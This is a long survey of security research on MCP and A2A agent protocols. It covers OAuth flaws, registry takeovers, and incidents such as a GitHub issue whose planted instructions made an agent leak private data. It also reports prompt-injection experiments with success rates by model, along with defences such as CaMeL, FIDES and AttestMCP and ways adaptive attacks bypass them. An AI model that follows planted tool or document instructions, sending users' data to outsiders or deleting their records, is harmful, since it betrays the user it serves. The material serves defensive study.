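A server can require OAuth and still implement it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers for nine types of flaw in four categories, using their own accounts and stopping before they reached anyone else's data. Their software raised 379 alerts, and they confirmed 325 of them by hand. Every server had at least one flaw, and 39 had flaws in three or more categories.

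In the table, the callback address is the place to which an authorization server sends the user's browser with the authorization code.

| Category and share of servers affected | Missing check | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration, 96.6% | Is a new client's callback address acceptable? | 114 |
| | Did this client ever register? | 12 |
| Open client environments, 85.7% | Does the request use PKCE in its secure form? | 81 |
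| | Can the user see where the code will go? | 72 |
| Delegated authorization, 15.1% | Does PKCE also protect the server's own login at the outside service? | 12 |
| | Is the final return address unaltered when it comes back? | 7 |
| Common OAuth mistakes, 28.6% | Does the callback address match the registered one? | 28 |
| | Has someone already used this code? | 6 |
| | Does the response belong to a login that this client started? | 3 |

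These counts add up to 335, ten more than the researchers' total. The researchers do not explain the difference, but it is too small to change the overall result.

One registration flaw, found on 114 servers, let an anonymous program register any callback address. If a user then approved the program's request, the authorization server sent the authorization code to that address. A second flaw, found on 12 servers, let a program use an identifier that the authorization server had never issued, and the consent page could then mislead the user about which program was requesting access.

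In open client environments, a server that does not require PKCE may let someone exchange an intercepted authorization code for a token. If the consent page hides the callback address, the user can't see that the code will go to another program on the same computer.

Delegated authorization uses two tokens, as in the calendar example. The calendar server may require PKCE from the assistant but omit it when logging in to the calendar company, a weakness the assistant cannot observe. Of the 119 servers, 81 log in to an outside service, and 18 of those 81 (22%) have this problem. The 15.1% rate understates the problem because it is calculated over all 119 servers.

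Of the 28 MCP servers that compared callback addresses badly, 15 accepted a completely different domain. Common OAuth mistakes also occur outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed, so a flaw on every server is close to normal for OAuth. PKCE could be bypassed on 68% of the MCP servers, compared with 43% of the ordinary providers that supported it.

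### How far the headline reaches

The 119 servers are not a random sample of the 2,428 that use OAuth. The researchers wanted to register their test client automatically, so they kept only the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic registration. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no login, 573 that they could not test and 7 that behaved irregularly.

The rate for registration flaws applies to servers that the researchers picked because they offered dynamic registration. A server without dynamic registration cannot accept a bad callback address through it. The researchers confirmed the flaw on 114 servers. Even if all 1,118 servers had it, they would make up 46% of the OAuth servers and 14% of all live servers.

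The selection may also have excluded more careful operators. Of the 573 servers that could not be tested, 316 had strict company access controls. Problems with PKCE and consent pages could be less common on those servers.

Open registration may not be a flaw. RFC 7591, the OAuth standard for dynamic registration, recommends accepting requests without prior authorization, for the sake of interoperability. An operator who follows that advice will receive callback addresses on unfamiliar domains, and many will belong to legitimate assistants that run in the cloud.

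Zhou and colleagues recommend accepting only addresses that match a list of permitted patterns, which would exclude arbitrary internet domains. This would stop the attack, but an assistant's makers would again need each operator's approval before their users could connect.

The vendors' response supports the researchers, who obtained nine vulnerability numbers, seven of them for this flaw. In one of these seven cases, a server that gives coding assistants access to error reports let anyone register a callback address. An attacker who persuaded a user to approve a login could have taken over that user's session.

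That attack depends on the user's approval, so what the consent page shows matters a great deal. Of the 119 servers in the sample, 114 accepted any callback address and 72 hid the address from the user, so at least 67 (114 + 72 − 119) did both. On those servers, more than half of the sample, a stranger can choose where the code goes without the user seeing the address. This is better evidence of danger than the 96.6% figure, because open registration is tolerable only if a later step reveals who is asking.

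Even excluding the registration flaws, 102 servers had a PKCE or consent problem. Accepting a desktop client's request without PKCE is an implementation flaw, since OAuth 2.1 requires the authorization server to reject it. The study predates MCP's deprecation of dynamic registration, so it cannot show whether operators have moved to metadata documents.

Some of these flaws come from shared code. Doyensec's *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare*, an article sponsored by the access-control company Teleport, lists two vulnerabilities in a single OAuth library, "workers-oauth-provider". One let callers bypass PKCE (CVE-2025-4144), and the other was a faulty check of callback addresses (CVE-2025-4143). Developers who use such a library inherit its flaws and get the fixes when they update.

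### One caller's permission, another caller's request

Even after a user logs in correctly, a server can use that user's permission to answer someone else's request. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. Suppose the calendar server gets a token for the user's calendar and keeps it in memory. A colleague's assistant then asks the same server for Friday's entries. If the server uses the stored token without checking whose it is, the colleague receives the user's entries. Nobody has stolen a credential, and the calendar company sees an ordinary request.

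Huang and colleagues examined the source code of 6,137 server projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their software traced each tool from the incoming call to the sensitive operation, such as reading a file, and looked for a permission check between them. When the code analysis was inconclusive, they ran the server and tried the call. They classified 2,846 projects, or 46.4%, as vulnerable.

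The paper's breakdown by category lists 2,554 secure projects. Adding the vulnerable ones gives 5,400, which leaves 737 projects unaccounted for. If the software did not classify those 737, then 52.7% of the projects it did classify were vulnerable.

The label "caller identity confusion" covers more than reused permissions. By the paper's counts, 1,279 projects have no permission check at all, and 1,639 check while running but rely on shared memory or on incomplete checks. Only 242 have the most literal form of the problem, in which the project checks once and then applies the result to every caller, as in the calendar example. Some projects fit more than one of these descriptions.

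These are also projects, not deployments. About 85% of them had 50 stars or fewer on GitHub, so many may have hardly any users. A host starts a local server for its own use, so there is usually no second caller to confuse with the first. A server that one person runs for a single account has the same protection, as long as outsiders can't reach it.

Popular projects do not look safer. The software flagged about 65% of the projects with more than 1,000 stars. Huang and colleagues separately reviewed 87 popular MCP projects and found that eight (9%) had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The two reviews used different criteria, and a missing caller check is much more common than a confirmed way to take over the machine.

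Huang and colleagues hold developers, not the MCP specification, responsible for the missing check. That is right for servers that have adopted MCP's authorization, but for other servers the missing check is a gap in the specification. Even a server that validates each caller's token can pick the wrong stored token for the calendar company, and in June 2025 the specification dropped its rule requiring a secure mapping between the two tokens.

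### Registry entries and source code

People find many MCP servers through public directories called registries. Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 entries from six registries in June and July 2025 for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. Most entries pointed to projects on GitHub, and the registries did little to check whether the original owners still controlled those projects.

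When developers delete or rename their GitHub accounts, someone else can claim the old name. Li and Gao found 212 registry entries that a stranger could take over after a deletion and 304 after a renaming. Together these are about 1% of the entries in the four registries that link to projects elsewhere. A user who follows such an entry could install the stranger's program under the original name. Li and Gao did not report how often anyone had taken over an entry this way.

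The researchers also searched 5,659 configuration examples on one registry, mcp.so, for credentials. Nine contained a GitHub token that a developer had published by mistake, and five of those tokens still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied a working token could have changed the developer's public projects, including MCP servers that other people run. Tokens with a one-hour lifetime would almost certainly have expired before the researchers found them.

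Remote servers have the same problem. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September the firm Ox Security counted 15,465 servers in three registries. These used 5,095 different hostnames, of which more than 2% no longer led anywhere and some were for sale. A buyer could run a server at the old address and obtain a valid TLS certificate for it. The assistant's connection check would succeed even if the user had approved the domain's previous owner, because TLS only verifies who controls the domain now.

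Studies that scan code for weaknesses disagree widely. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a July 2026 study of 64,611 servers in which existing scanners flagged 96.89% as risky. That study found the scanners' signals unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) has the newest large collection, with 10,121 servers and 90,200 tools, and compares its detector with four others. As long as detectors differ this much, a count of "vulnerable servers" depends on the detector as well as the servers.

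Estimates of hostile content are similarly uncertain. Li and Gao found suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions on 18 servers, out of tens of thousands of entries. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and others that reported poisoned tools in 5.5% of 1,899 projects, or about 104. The two teams evidently used different definitions. Neither figure covers ordinary results that contain a stranger's text, such as a calendar invitation, because that text isn't in the server's code.

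*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on output schemas and similar checks. It draws on 833 confirmed fault reports from 473 actively maintained projects, and the faults included failures to enforce schemas and to validate security settings. Each project had at least five contributors and a hundred commits, so the faults are not confined to abandoned experiments. The 55 developers surveyed for the paper had met, on average, 20 of the 27 kinds of fault in its classification.

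*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) found 24 confirmed entries about MCP in the public catalogue of numbered vulnerabilities up to February 2026. Eighteen involved poor input validation, four inadequate access control and three gaps in the protocol, with one entry counted in two categories. Eleven were in servers, eight in clients and five in the shared software kits.

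The catalogue mostly records defects in widely used software. If an operator puts a sound program on the internet without a login, there is usually no defect in the program to record. The catalogue's four access-control entries are therefore compatible with the 3,233 open servers, and do not show that access control is a minor problem.

### Incidents and the checks that were missing

Measurements show how common a missing check is and incidents show the harm it can do, but neither shows both. The open customer database comes closest because it turned up in a random selection, but the researchers showed only that outsiders could read the records, not that any had.

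A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), a volunteer network that tracks attacks, examined 14 days of logs from one small web host and found systematic searches for MCP servers among the usual automated probes, although the host ran none. Logs from one host don't show how widespread these searches are, but operators can't count on an unlisted address staying unnoticed.

In May 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated a data leak through GitHub's MCP server. According to Censys, the researchers placed instructions in a public issue, a message that outsiders can post about a project. When an agent read the issue through the server, it followed the instructions and revealed information about the user's private projects. This was a demonstration and not a known attack on customers.

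The user's agent had a valid credential that covered both the public project and the private ones, so no login check failed. MCP's current rules would not reliably prevent the leak, because they only recommend that clients validate results. A credential limited to the public project would have blocked access to the private ones, whatever the model did.

Ox Security described a different kind of excess permission in September 2026. According to Muncaster, its researchers connected the coding agent Claude Code to a malicious server. The server first requested a harmless file, and the user approved with an "always allow" setting. The server then requested a sensitive file and received it without the user being asked again. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour of the setting and that the model's ability to detect malicious content is not a security boundary.

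Anthropic's answer is consistent, but it leaves the user with a poor choice between approving every call and giving up control over later ones. Nothing checked whether the user meant to include the second file when approving the first. MCP only recommends that clients ask before sensitive operations, so a compliant client can behave this way. The test used Haiku 3.5, an old model, but a better model would not change what the setting permits.

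Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city all fixed the same flaw, according to the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. The flaw, server-side request forgery, occurs when a server fetches a web address supplied by a caller without checking whether the address leads into a private network.

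The caller can then go through the server to reach systems closed to outsiders. Wiz confirmed on a small number of other servers that such a request could return temporary cloud credentials. MCP's rules for tools already require servers to validate inputs, so this is an implementation flaw, and the operators fixed it. Five unrelated organisations made the same mistake, which suggests that a general duty to validate inputs is easy to overlook when a tool exists to fetch pages.

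The most recent case concerns Langflow, an open-source program for building agents. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes a security bulletin that IBM published on 28 October 2026. Langflow's automatic login, which was on by default, gave unauthenticated callers a full administrator session, including access and refresh tokens (CVE-2026-93680). A second critical flaw in the affected versions involved code execution and also required no account.

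The developers had previously tried to fix the automatic login by shortening the lifetime of the tokens it issued, without adding the missing check of who was requesting them. This limited how long a stolen token would work, but it helped little while anyone could request a new one. MCP's OAuth rules require that check only of products that adopt them.

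## Experiments with agents that receive hostile content

Even a sound login check does not stop an attacker who plants hostile text, because the agent that reads it already has permission to act. To test such attacks, researchers give an agent test tools, put hostile text where the agent will read it, and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

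### The same tools with and without MCP

Most of these experiments test only agents that use MCP, so they can't show whether the protocol adds to the risk. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) built two versions of the same agent, one that called its tools through MCP servers and one that called equivalent functions directly. The hostile text, prompting and network delay were the same in both.

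They ran 847 scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They adapted 710 scenarios from two existing benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote the other 137 to test features particular to MCP. The last column of the table gives the results with AttestMCP, their proposed extension to MCP.

| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in a document or record | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
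| Hostile text in a tool's response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Text from one server that affects the use of another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Prompt that a server sends to the host's model | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Attacks also succeeded more often when more servers were connected. The success rate was 47.8% when the attacker controlled the only server and 78.3% when one of five servers was hostile. Instructing the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks only from 61.3% to 47.2%.

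Maloyan and Namiot summarize the effect of MCP as an increase of "23–41%" in attack success. These are percentage points, and the range leaves out the smallest increase in their table, 16.6 points. The relative increases are larger, with success rising by about half for hostile documents and roughly tripling for cross-server attacks.

The two overall figures also cover different attacks, since the 52.8% includes server-sent prompts, which have no counterpart without MCP. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) averages only the three attack types that both versions faced, and the figure is still higher with MCP (53.7%) than without it (26.4%).

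The cause of the difference is less clear. A model receives only the text that the host puts in its context, not the protocol itself, so it should have responded in much the same way if both versions supplied the same tool descriptions and results. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the difference to the lack of boundaries between servers, but direct function calls don't normally have such boundaries either. They did not change one feature of the connection at a time, so the difference may come from MCP or from the way these particular agents presented tool results to the model.

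### Prompts sent by servers

The attack with the highest success rate used sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server send its own prompts to the host's model. None of the three hosts that Maloyan and Namiot examined showed the user that these prompts came from a server. The attack's success rate ranged from 58.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 72.1% on Llama.

The July 2026 revision deprecates sampling. The Agentic AI Foundation advises servers to call a model provider directly instead, and keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months before removing them. Under the Model Context Protocol proposal, sampling was to keep working in versions released during the following year. But sampling usually relies on requests that the server starts. According to the documentation for the protocol's official Python kit, a connection on the July revision has no channel for these requests, so an attempt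 to send one fails. The 67.2% therefore applies mainly to hosts that still accept older revisions.

### AttestMCP and its cost in completed tasks

AttestMCP adds four main protections:

- A certificate, signed by an authority such as a platform vendor, lists the capabilities a server may use.
- An authentication code on each message reveals any change to it, and a timestamp and a one-time number prevent replays.
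- A label tells the host that a prompt came from a server and not from the user.
- The user must consent before data from one server flows to another.

The median delay is 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the client has cached the certificate, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond. The main cost comes from restricting data that passes between servers. Maloyan and Namiot measured it at three levels of isolation:

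| Data passing between servers | Successful cross-server attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed, as in MCP | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user consents | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The paper describes consent as AttestMCP's default, which should correspond to a cross-server attack success rate of 31.7%. But it reports 8.7% for AttestMCP, the same figure as for blocking all cross-server data, and does not explain why the two match. If the evaluation used strict isolation, the 12.4% overall figure comes from a setting in which the agent loses about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Using 31.7% instead would raise the simple average of the four attack types from 13.2% to 18.9%. That would still be a large improvement on plain MCP, but no single setting should be expected to give both 8.7% attack success and 87.4% task completion.

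Authentication does not readily explain the reported fall for hostile documents, from 47.8% to 18.4%, because an honest server's authentication code would also cover an invitation from a stranger. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that AttestMCP does not address malicious content from an authorized server. The consent rule may have stopped attacks that needed another server to send data out, but Maloyan and Namiot did not test the four protections separately.

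For their figures, they also assumed that users read each consent request carefully. They did not test attackers who try to get around AttestMCP, for example by making a harmful transfer look routine.

### Whether newer models resist better

All three models in that study date from 2024. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models, several of them much newer, in July 2026. They connected each model to an honest server and a malicious one, and mostly put the hostile text in the malicious server's tool descriptions. They repeated 45 scenarios across 12 frameworks, which are the software that links a model to its tools.

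Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, but the rate for individual models ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. GPT-5.5's rate was 12.4%. Anthropic's models improved from one generation to the next, with Sonnet's rate falling from 14.5% in version 4.5 to 1.9% in version 5. Mistral Large's rate rose from 21.6% in version 2 to 43.7% in version 3.

Shaikh and Montaruli counted an attack as successful once the agent issued a tool call that served the attacker. The planted secret reached the attacker's address in only 255 tests, or 2.8% of those that produced a result. That figure understates the possible harm, because many of the malicious tools recorded the call without sending anything.

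*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) gives a more direct comparison because it tests the same attacks on older and newer models. It studies WebMCP, a related interface through which web pages offer tools to agents. The older models are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which Maloyan and Namiot also used, and the newer ones are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four attacks depended on the wording of a tool description. Average success fell from 74% to 59%, from 52% to 39% and from 35% to 17% for three of them, and stayed at 36% for the fourth. Two other attacks exploited the way pages register tools, and these worked every time on the older models and 94% and 100% of the time on the newer ones. A better model can recognize suspicious wording, but it has little evidence of an attack if the interface presents a hostile tool as an ordinary one.

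More capable models are not reliably more resistant to hostile content. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, used 1,348 malicious cases and found that more capable models were often easier to exploit. In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with the same surrounding software and also found no consistent link between capability and resistance. Average success ranged from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. Two small models that run on a desktop computer, with about three billion parameters each, did slightly better than GPT-5.5.

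Models' rankings for resistance to attack can reverse between benchmarks. When Birhan and colleagues hid instructions in files that the agent read, GPT-4.1 resisted every attack and GPT-5.5 resisted none. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, also put hostile text in tool results, but their attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. The two studies used different attacks and different tests of success, so a low attack success rate in one of them is weak evidence of general resistance.

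A low success rate per attempt also gives limited protection when an attacker can easily try many times, for example by sending a hundred calendar invitations. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The observed rate was lower because some targets resisted repeated attempts.

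Many attacks are harder to carry out against newer models, but different developers' models differ widely in their resistance. It is unknown whether newer models have also narrowed the gap between agents with and without MCP, because these newer experiments did not repeat Maloyan and Namiot's comparison.

### Attacks that do not pass through the model

In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of attacks, with 17 types aimed at four parts of an MCP system. They ran each applicable type 15 times on three hosts: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, an OpenAI host with GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor.

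| Part attacked | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client, for example through a hostile prompt | 33.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Connection between client and server | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Server and its tools | 78.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Host machine and its configuration | 58.3% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The choice of host matters most in the first row, where the model can refuse the attack. Claude Desktop refused every direct prompt injection, while Cursor followed every one. The attacks on the connection redirected the client to another service or altered messages in transit. No model could refuse these attacks, because nothing in its context revealed them.

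Hostile instructions in retrieved content succeeded in none of the 15 runs on the OpenAI host, but the host never refused them either. Yang and colleagues count a failure without a refusal as a technical error, such as a missing file, so the 0% success rate provides little evidence about GPT-4.1's resistance.

Success rates depend heavily on how each team builds an attack. Altering messages in transit worked every time for Yang and colleagues but 25.2% of the time for Birhan and colleagues. The 100% rate shows that these attacks can work under the test conditions, but not every deployed connection is open to them, because a correctly configured TLS connection protects messages in transit.

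### Limiting what untrusted data can influence

Some defences are designed to limit what the agent can do after hostile text has misled the model. Information-flow control does this by attaching a label to each piece of data and having ordinary software check the labels before a tool runs.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, define a label as L = (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is its level of trust. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter value of each part:

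(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

Suppose each label lists who may read the data and whether it is trusted. The user's calendar entries have the label ({user, Dana}, trusted), and a stranger's invitation has ({user, Dana, stranger}, suspicious). Once the assistant has read both, its context has the label ({user, Dana}, suspicious). If the deletion tool requires trusted data, the software refuses to run it, however the model interprets the invitation. It also refuses to email the context to the stranger, who is not a permitted reader.

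CaMeL, a system from 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, a privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a short program. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. Suppose the user asks the system to send Dana a summary of Friday's invitations. The program fetches the invitations, has the quarantined model summarize them and sends Dana the summary. A hostile invitation can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step that deletes a meeting.

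CaMeL also checks security policies before each tool call, because hostile text can change a value inside a permitted step, such as the address the agent sends a file to. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns with these checks on and off. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

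The original evaluation was more favourable. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kinds it was meant to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a larger loss, averaging 21.6 percentage points across five models, on a benchmark of professional tasks divided among several agents. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better models do seem to lose less performance under this defence.

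One practical difficulty in using CaMeL with MCP is that the privileged model must know the format of a tool's result in advance, because it writes the code that handles the result before the tool returns it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the return format to every tool. MCP's optional output schemas could supply this information where servers declare them.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which labels data for both confidentiality and trust and stores data in named variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents, or have a separate model extract something from it. This keeps hostile text out of the planning model's context and avoids lowering the trust level of everything that follows.

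FIDES depends on correct labels. Its developers evaluated it on AgentDojo, which has no labels, so they had to add their own. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that the developers excluded two injections as outside the scope of their policies. Narisetty and colleagues found no headline figure for FIDES's overhead, and warn that the deployed version treats data as trusted if its label is forgotten. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives some idea of the overhead for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A version of FIDES added 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used in total, because it sent the planner the full history at every step. A version of CaMeL added 1.88 times as many. Attacks that altered what appeared on the screen still succeeded against the strongest extra checks in that study.

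Like the colour scheme for tools described earlier, labels can block legitimate work, because combining data can never raise the trust level. APPA, which a software vendor developed, tries to let such work proceed. It can obtain approval for one exact call, or have a temporary branch of the agent read the untrusted text and return only one of a fixed set of answers. The second method, like a strict output schema, keeps out the text's wording, but the answer can still be false.

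APPA can run at an MCP gateway, and it checks a call before the tool acts. A check on data already in the context would come too late to stop a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in one step. Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 benchmark runs with APPA's protection, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks.

### When one protected agent instructs another

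Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a system of several agents can still be attacked when every agent is protected by CaMeL. They tested an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL without extra policies. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Hostile text in the database reached the orchestrator as untrusted data, and the orchestrator's program put it into a message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

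The same thing could happen between the user's assistant and Dana's scheduling agent. If the assistant includes an invitation's text in an A2A request, the scheduling agent cannot reliably tell that a stranger wrote part of it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending instructions and data through separate channels. The receiving agent's planner reads only the instructions, and the software refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with separate channels. Separating the channels lowered the completion rate for professional tasks by an average of 3.2 percentage points, on top of the loss from CaMeL itself. An A2A message has separate parts that could carry the two channels, but A2A does not require the sender to keep untrusted text out of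 the instructions.

### Signed tool definitions

Information-flow control limits what happens after the model has read hostile text, while signed definitions let the client check a tool before the model reads its description. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that each provider sign a tool's name, description, input and output formats, version and required permissions. The client verifies the signature with the provider's public key. Any change requires a new signed version, which the user must approve.

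This would prevent a stranger from publishing a copy of a well-known calendar tool under the original provider's name. It would also reveal changes like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration described earlier, in which a harmless description was altered after installation. In tests by Yang and colleagues, attacks that made a tool malicious after it was trusted succeeded 73% to 93% of the time, depending on the host.

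ETDI's protection has not been measured. Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that the design is feasible, and Yang and colleagues' comparison of MCP security research lists no benchmark for it. No experiment has tested it against attackers who adapt to it. Such an attacker could change what the server does without changing the signed definition. ETDI can include a fingerprint of the interface behind the tool, but two programs with the same interface can behave very differently. A provider can also sign a hostile description from the start.

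The loss of usefulness is also unmeasured. Users would have to approve every update, even a spelling correction, and may stop reading the requests. Clients would need a trustworthy source for each provider's key.

A client can detect changed descriptions without signatures by storing a fingerprint of each one and comparing it next time. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that did this. They reported the problem to the maintainers of an MCP software kit, who rejected the report and said that protection should come from the host's review of tool calls. The specification recommends this review but does not require it.

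One framework, Pydantic AI, refuses two tools with the same name. This check blocked the 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name. The attack success rate was 16.6% for Pydantic AI and between 23.4% and 26.1% for nine other frameworks. The check can also cause a clash between two legitimate servers whose tools share a name, unless something renames one of the tools.

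### Input and output filters

Filters scan the user's request, tool descriptions or tool results for hostile text. Some match fixed patterns. Others use a second model to classify the text, so they rely on that model's judgement instead of the agent's.

Shaikh and Montaruli built a pattern filter for tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, or 7.2%. The missed attacks either put their text outside the description or used wording that the patterns did not cover. At that false-alarm rate, a user with five servers and ten tools on each would have about four wrongly flagged tools. Six of the nine false alarms were helpful descriptions that named another tool for a legitimate reason.

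Birhan and colleagues used a model without tools as the filter. Across eight types of attack, checking the user's request reduced average success from 80.6% to 50.6%, checking tool descriptions and results reduced it to 53.8%, and doing both reduced it to 41.2%. Attacks that redirected the connection still worked every time. The experiment measured only attack success, so it doesn't show how many ordinary requests the filter would block.

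A filter on results acts after the tool has run, so it can keep a hostile sentence from the model but can't restore a meeting the tool has already deleted. Birhan and colleagues also let content through whenever the filter itself failed. This keeps the agent working during an outage, but it gives an attacker a reason to make the filter fail.

Yang and colleagues added two existing protections to their test hosts. MCIP stopped an average of 17.9% of attacks across 11 types, and FAN stopped 28.9%. FAN's average includes two types it does not cover, which count as zero. On the other nine, it stopped about 35%. MCIP nearly doubled the cost of running Claude Desktop and raised Cursor's from $0.11 to $0.46 per round of tests, while FAN added little to either. On the OpenAI host, attacks in which one tool imitated another succeeded more often with MCIP (86.7%) than without it (53.3%), although with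 only 15 runs the difference could be due to chance.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nearly all these results come from attacks that researchers chose without regard to the defence. A real attacker can study the defence and change the text until something works. Narisetty and colleagues describe how Nasr and others used such adaptive attacks against twelve published defences that relied on filters, special prompts or extra training. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

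Defences that check actions with ordinary software should be harder to defeat, because an attacker must do more than persuade the model. The evidence for this is limited. Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test on Progent, which compares each tool call with rules about permitted tools and inputs. A language model writes and updates these rules, so the researchers designed hostile text to make that model permit the attacker's action.

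Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% with it when the attackers adapted. The last figure may be lower because the adapted text was worse at persuading the agent. The test used one small model and one handmade attack, and Narisetty and colleagues work for a firm that builds its products on this kind of defence. With Progent, completed tasks under attack also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

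CaMeL and FIDES have not had a comparable independent test. CaMeL's developers found ways to leak information past their own system, and the attack on three connected agents shows that someone who understands its design can bypass it.

An attacker can also look for tasks in which untrusted text is supposed to decide what the agent does. If a user asks the assistant to read a message and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar, the message must influence the action. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a similar benchmark task, in which the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested, and with policy checks off, an attack in the file succeeded. Asking the user to approve each resulting action would prevent this if the user reads the approval requests.

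## Proposals for narrower permissions and better-bound credentials

A narrow credential limits the damage when a misled agent makes a harmful call that filters and policy checks fail to stop. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) argues that A2A's credentials are too loose for payments, identity documents and personal data. A2A sets no maximum token lifetime and does not require a permission to name a particular payment. It also does not require the user to confirm a payment with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a text message.

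### A holiday for $1,550

In one example, a user asks an assistant to book a flight, a hotel and a taxi. The assistant reads the user's whole calendar, including medical appointments, to find free dates. It then gives a booking agent a payment token that stays valid for hours or days. A dishonest or misled booking agent could use that token for other purchases.

Louck and colleagues propose seven changes to A2A:

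| Change | Effect on the booking |
|---|---|
| Tokens for sensitive operations last 30 seconds to 5 minutes | The payment token expires soon after the booking |
| Scopes name the exact operation | A token covers $1,000 to Hotel X on one date, or shows only free dates in the calendar |
| Strong customer authentication | The bank asks the user for a text-message code or a biometric check |
| A consent field in messages and tasks | The user sees which data goes to whom, and why |
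| Direct transfer of sensitive data | Payment details bypass the agents |
| One approval for a related series | The user approves the hotel, flight and taxi together |
| Support for payment rules such as the EU's PSD2 | Payment agents have interfaces for the checks that the law requires |

In the revised booking, the assistant asks to share only the free dates. It then shows the user three amounts ($1,000 for the hotel, $500 for the flight and $50 for the taxi), and the user approves them together. The bank issues a five-minute token, which the assistant passes to the booking agent. When the booking agent asks for the payments, the bank has the user confirm them before any money moves.

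The token in this sequence permits more than the user approved. Its scope specifies a payment for the holiday on a given date, but not the three amounts. Unless the bank also stores the approved amounts, the booking agent could charge $1,200 for the hotel. The bank also issues the token before it contacts the user, so if the user takes six minutes to respond, the token will have expired and they will have to start again.

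Louck and colleagues did not test these changes, but support them with studies of other systems, such as smart homes and mobile payments. In their one experiment, an agent got a second agent to reveal information that the second had instructions to keep private. That is a reason to keep card numbers away from agents, but it does not show how well the other changes would work.

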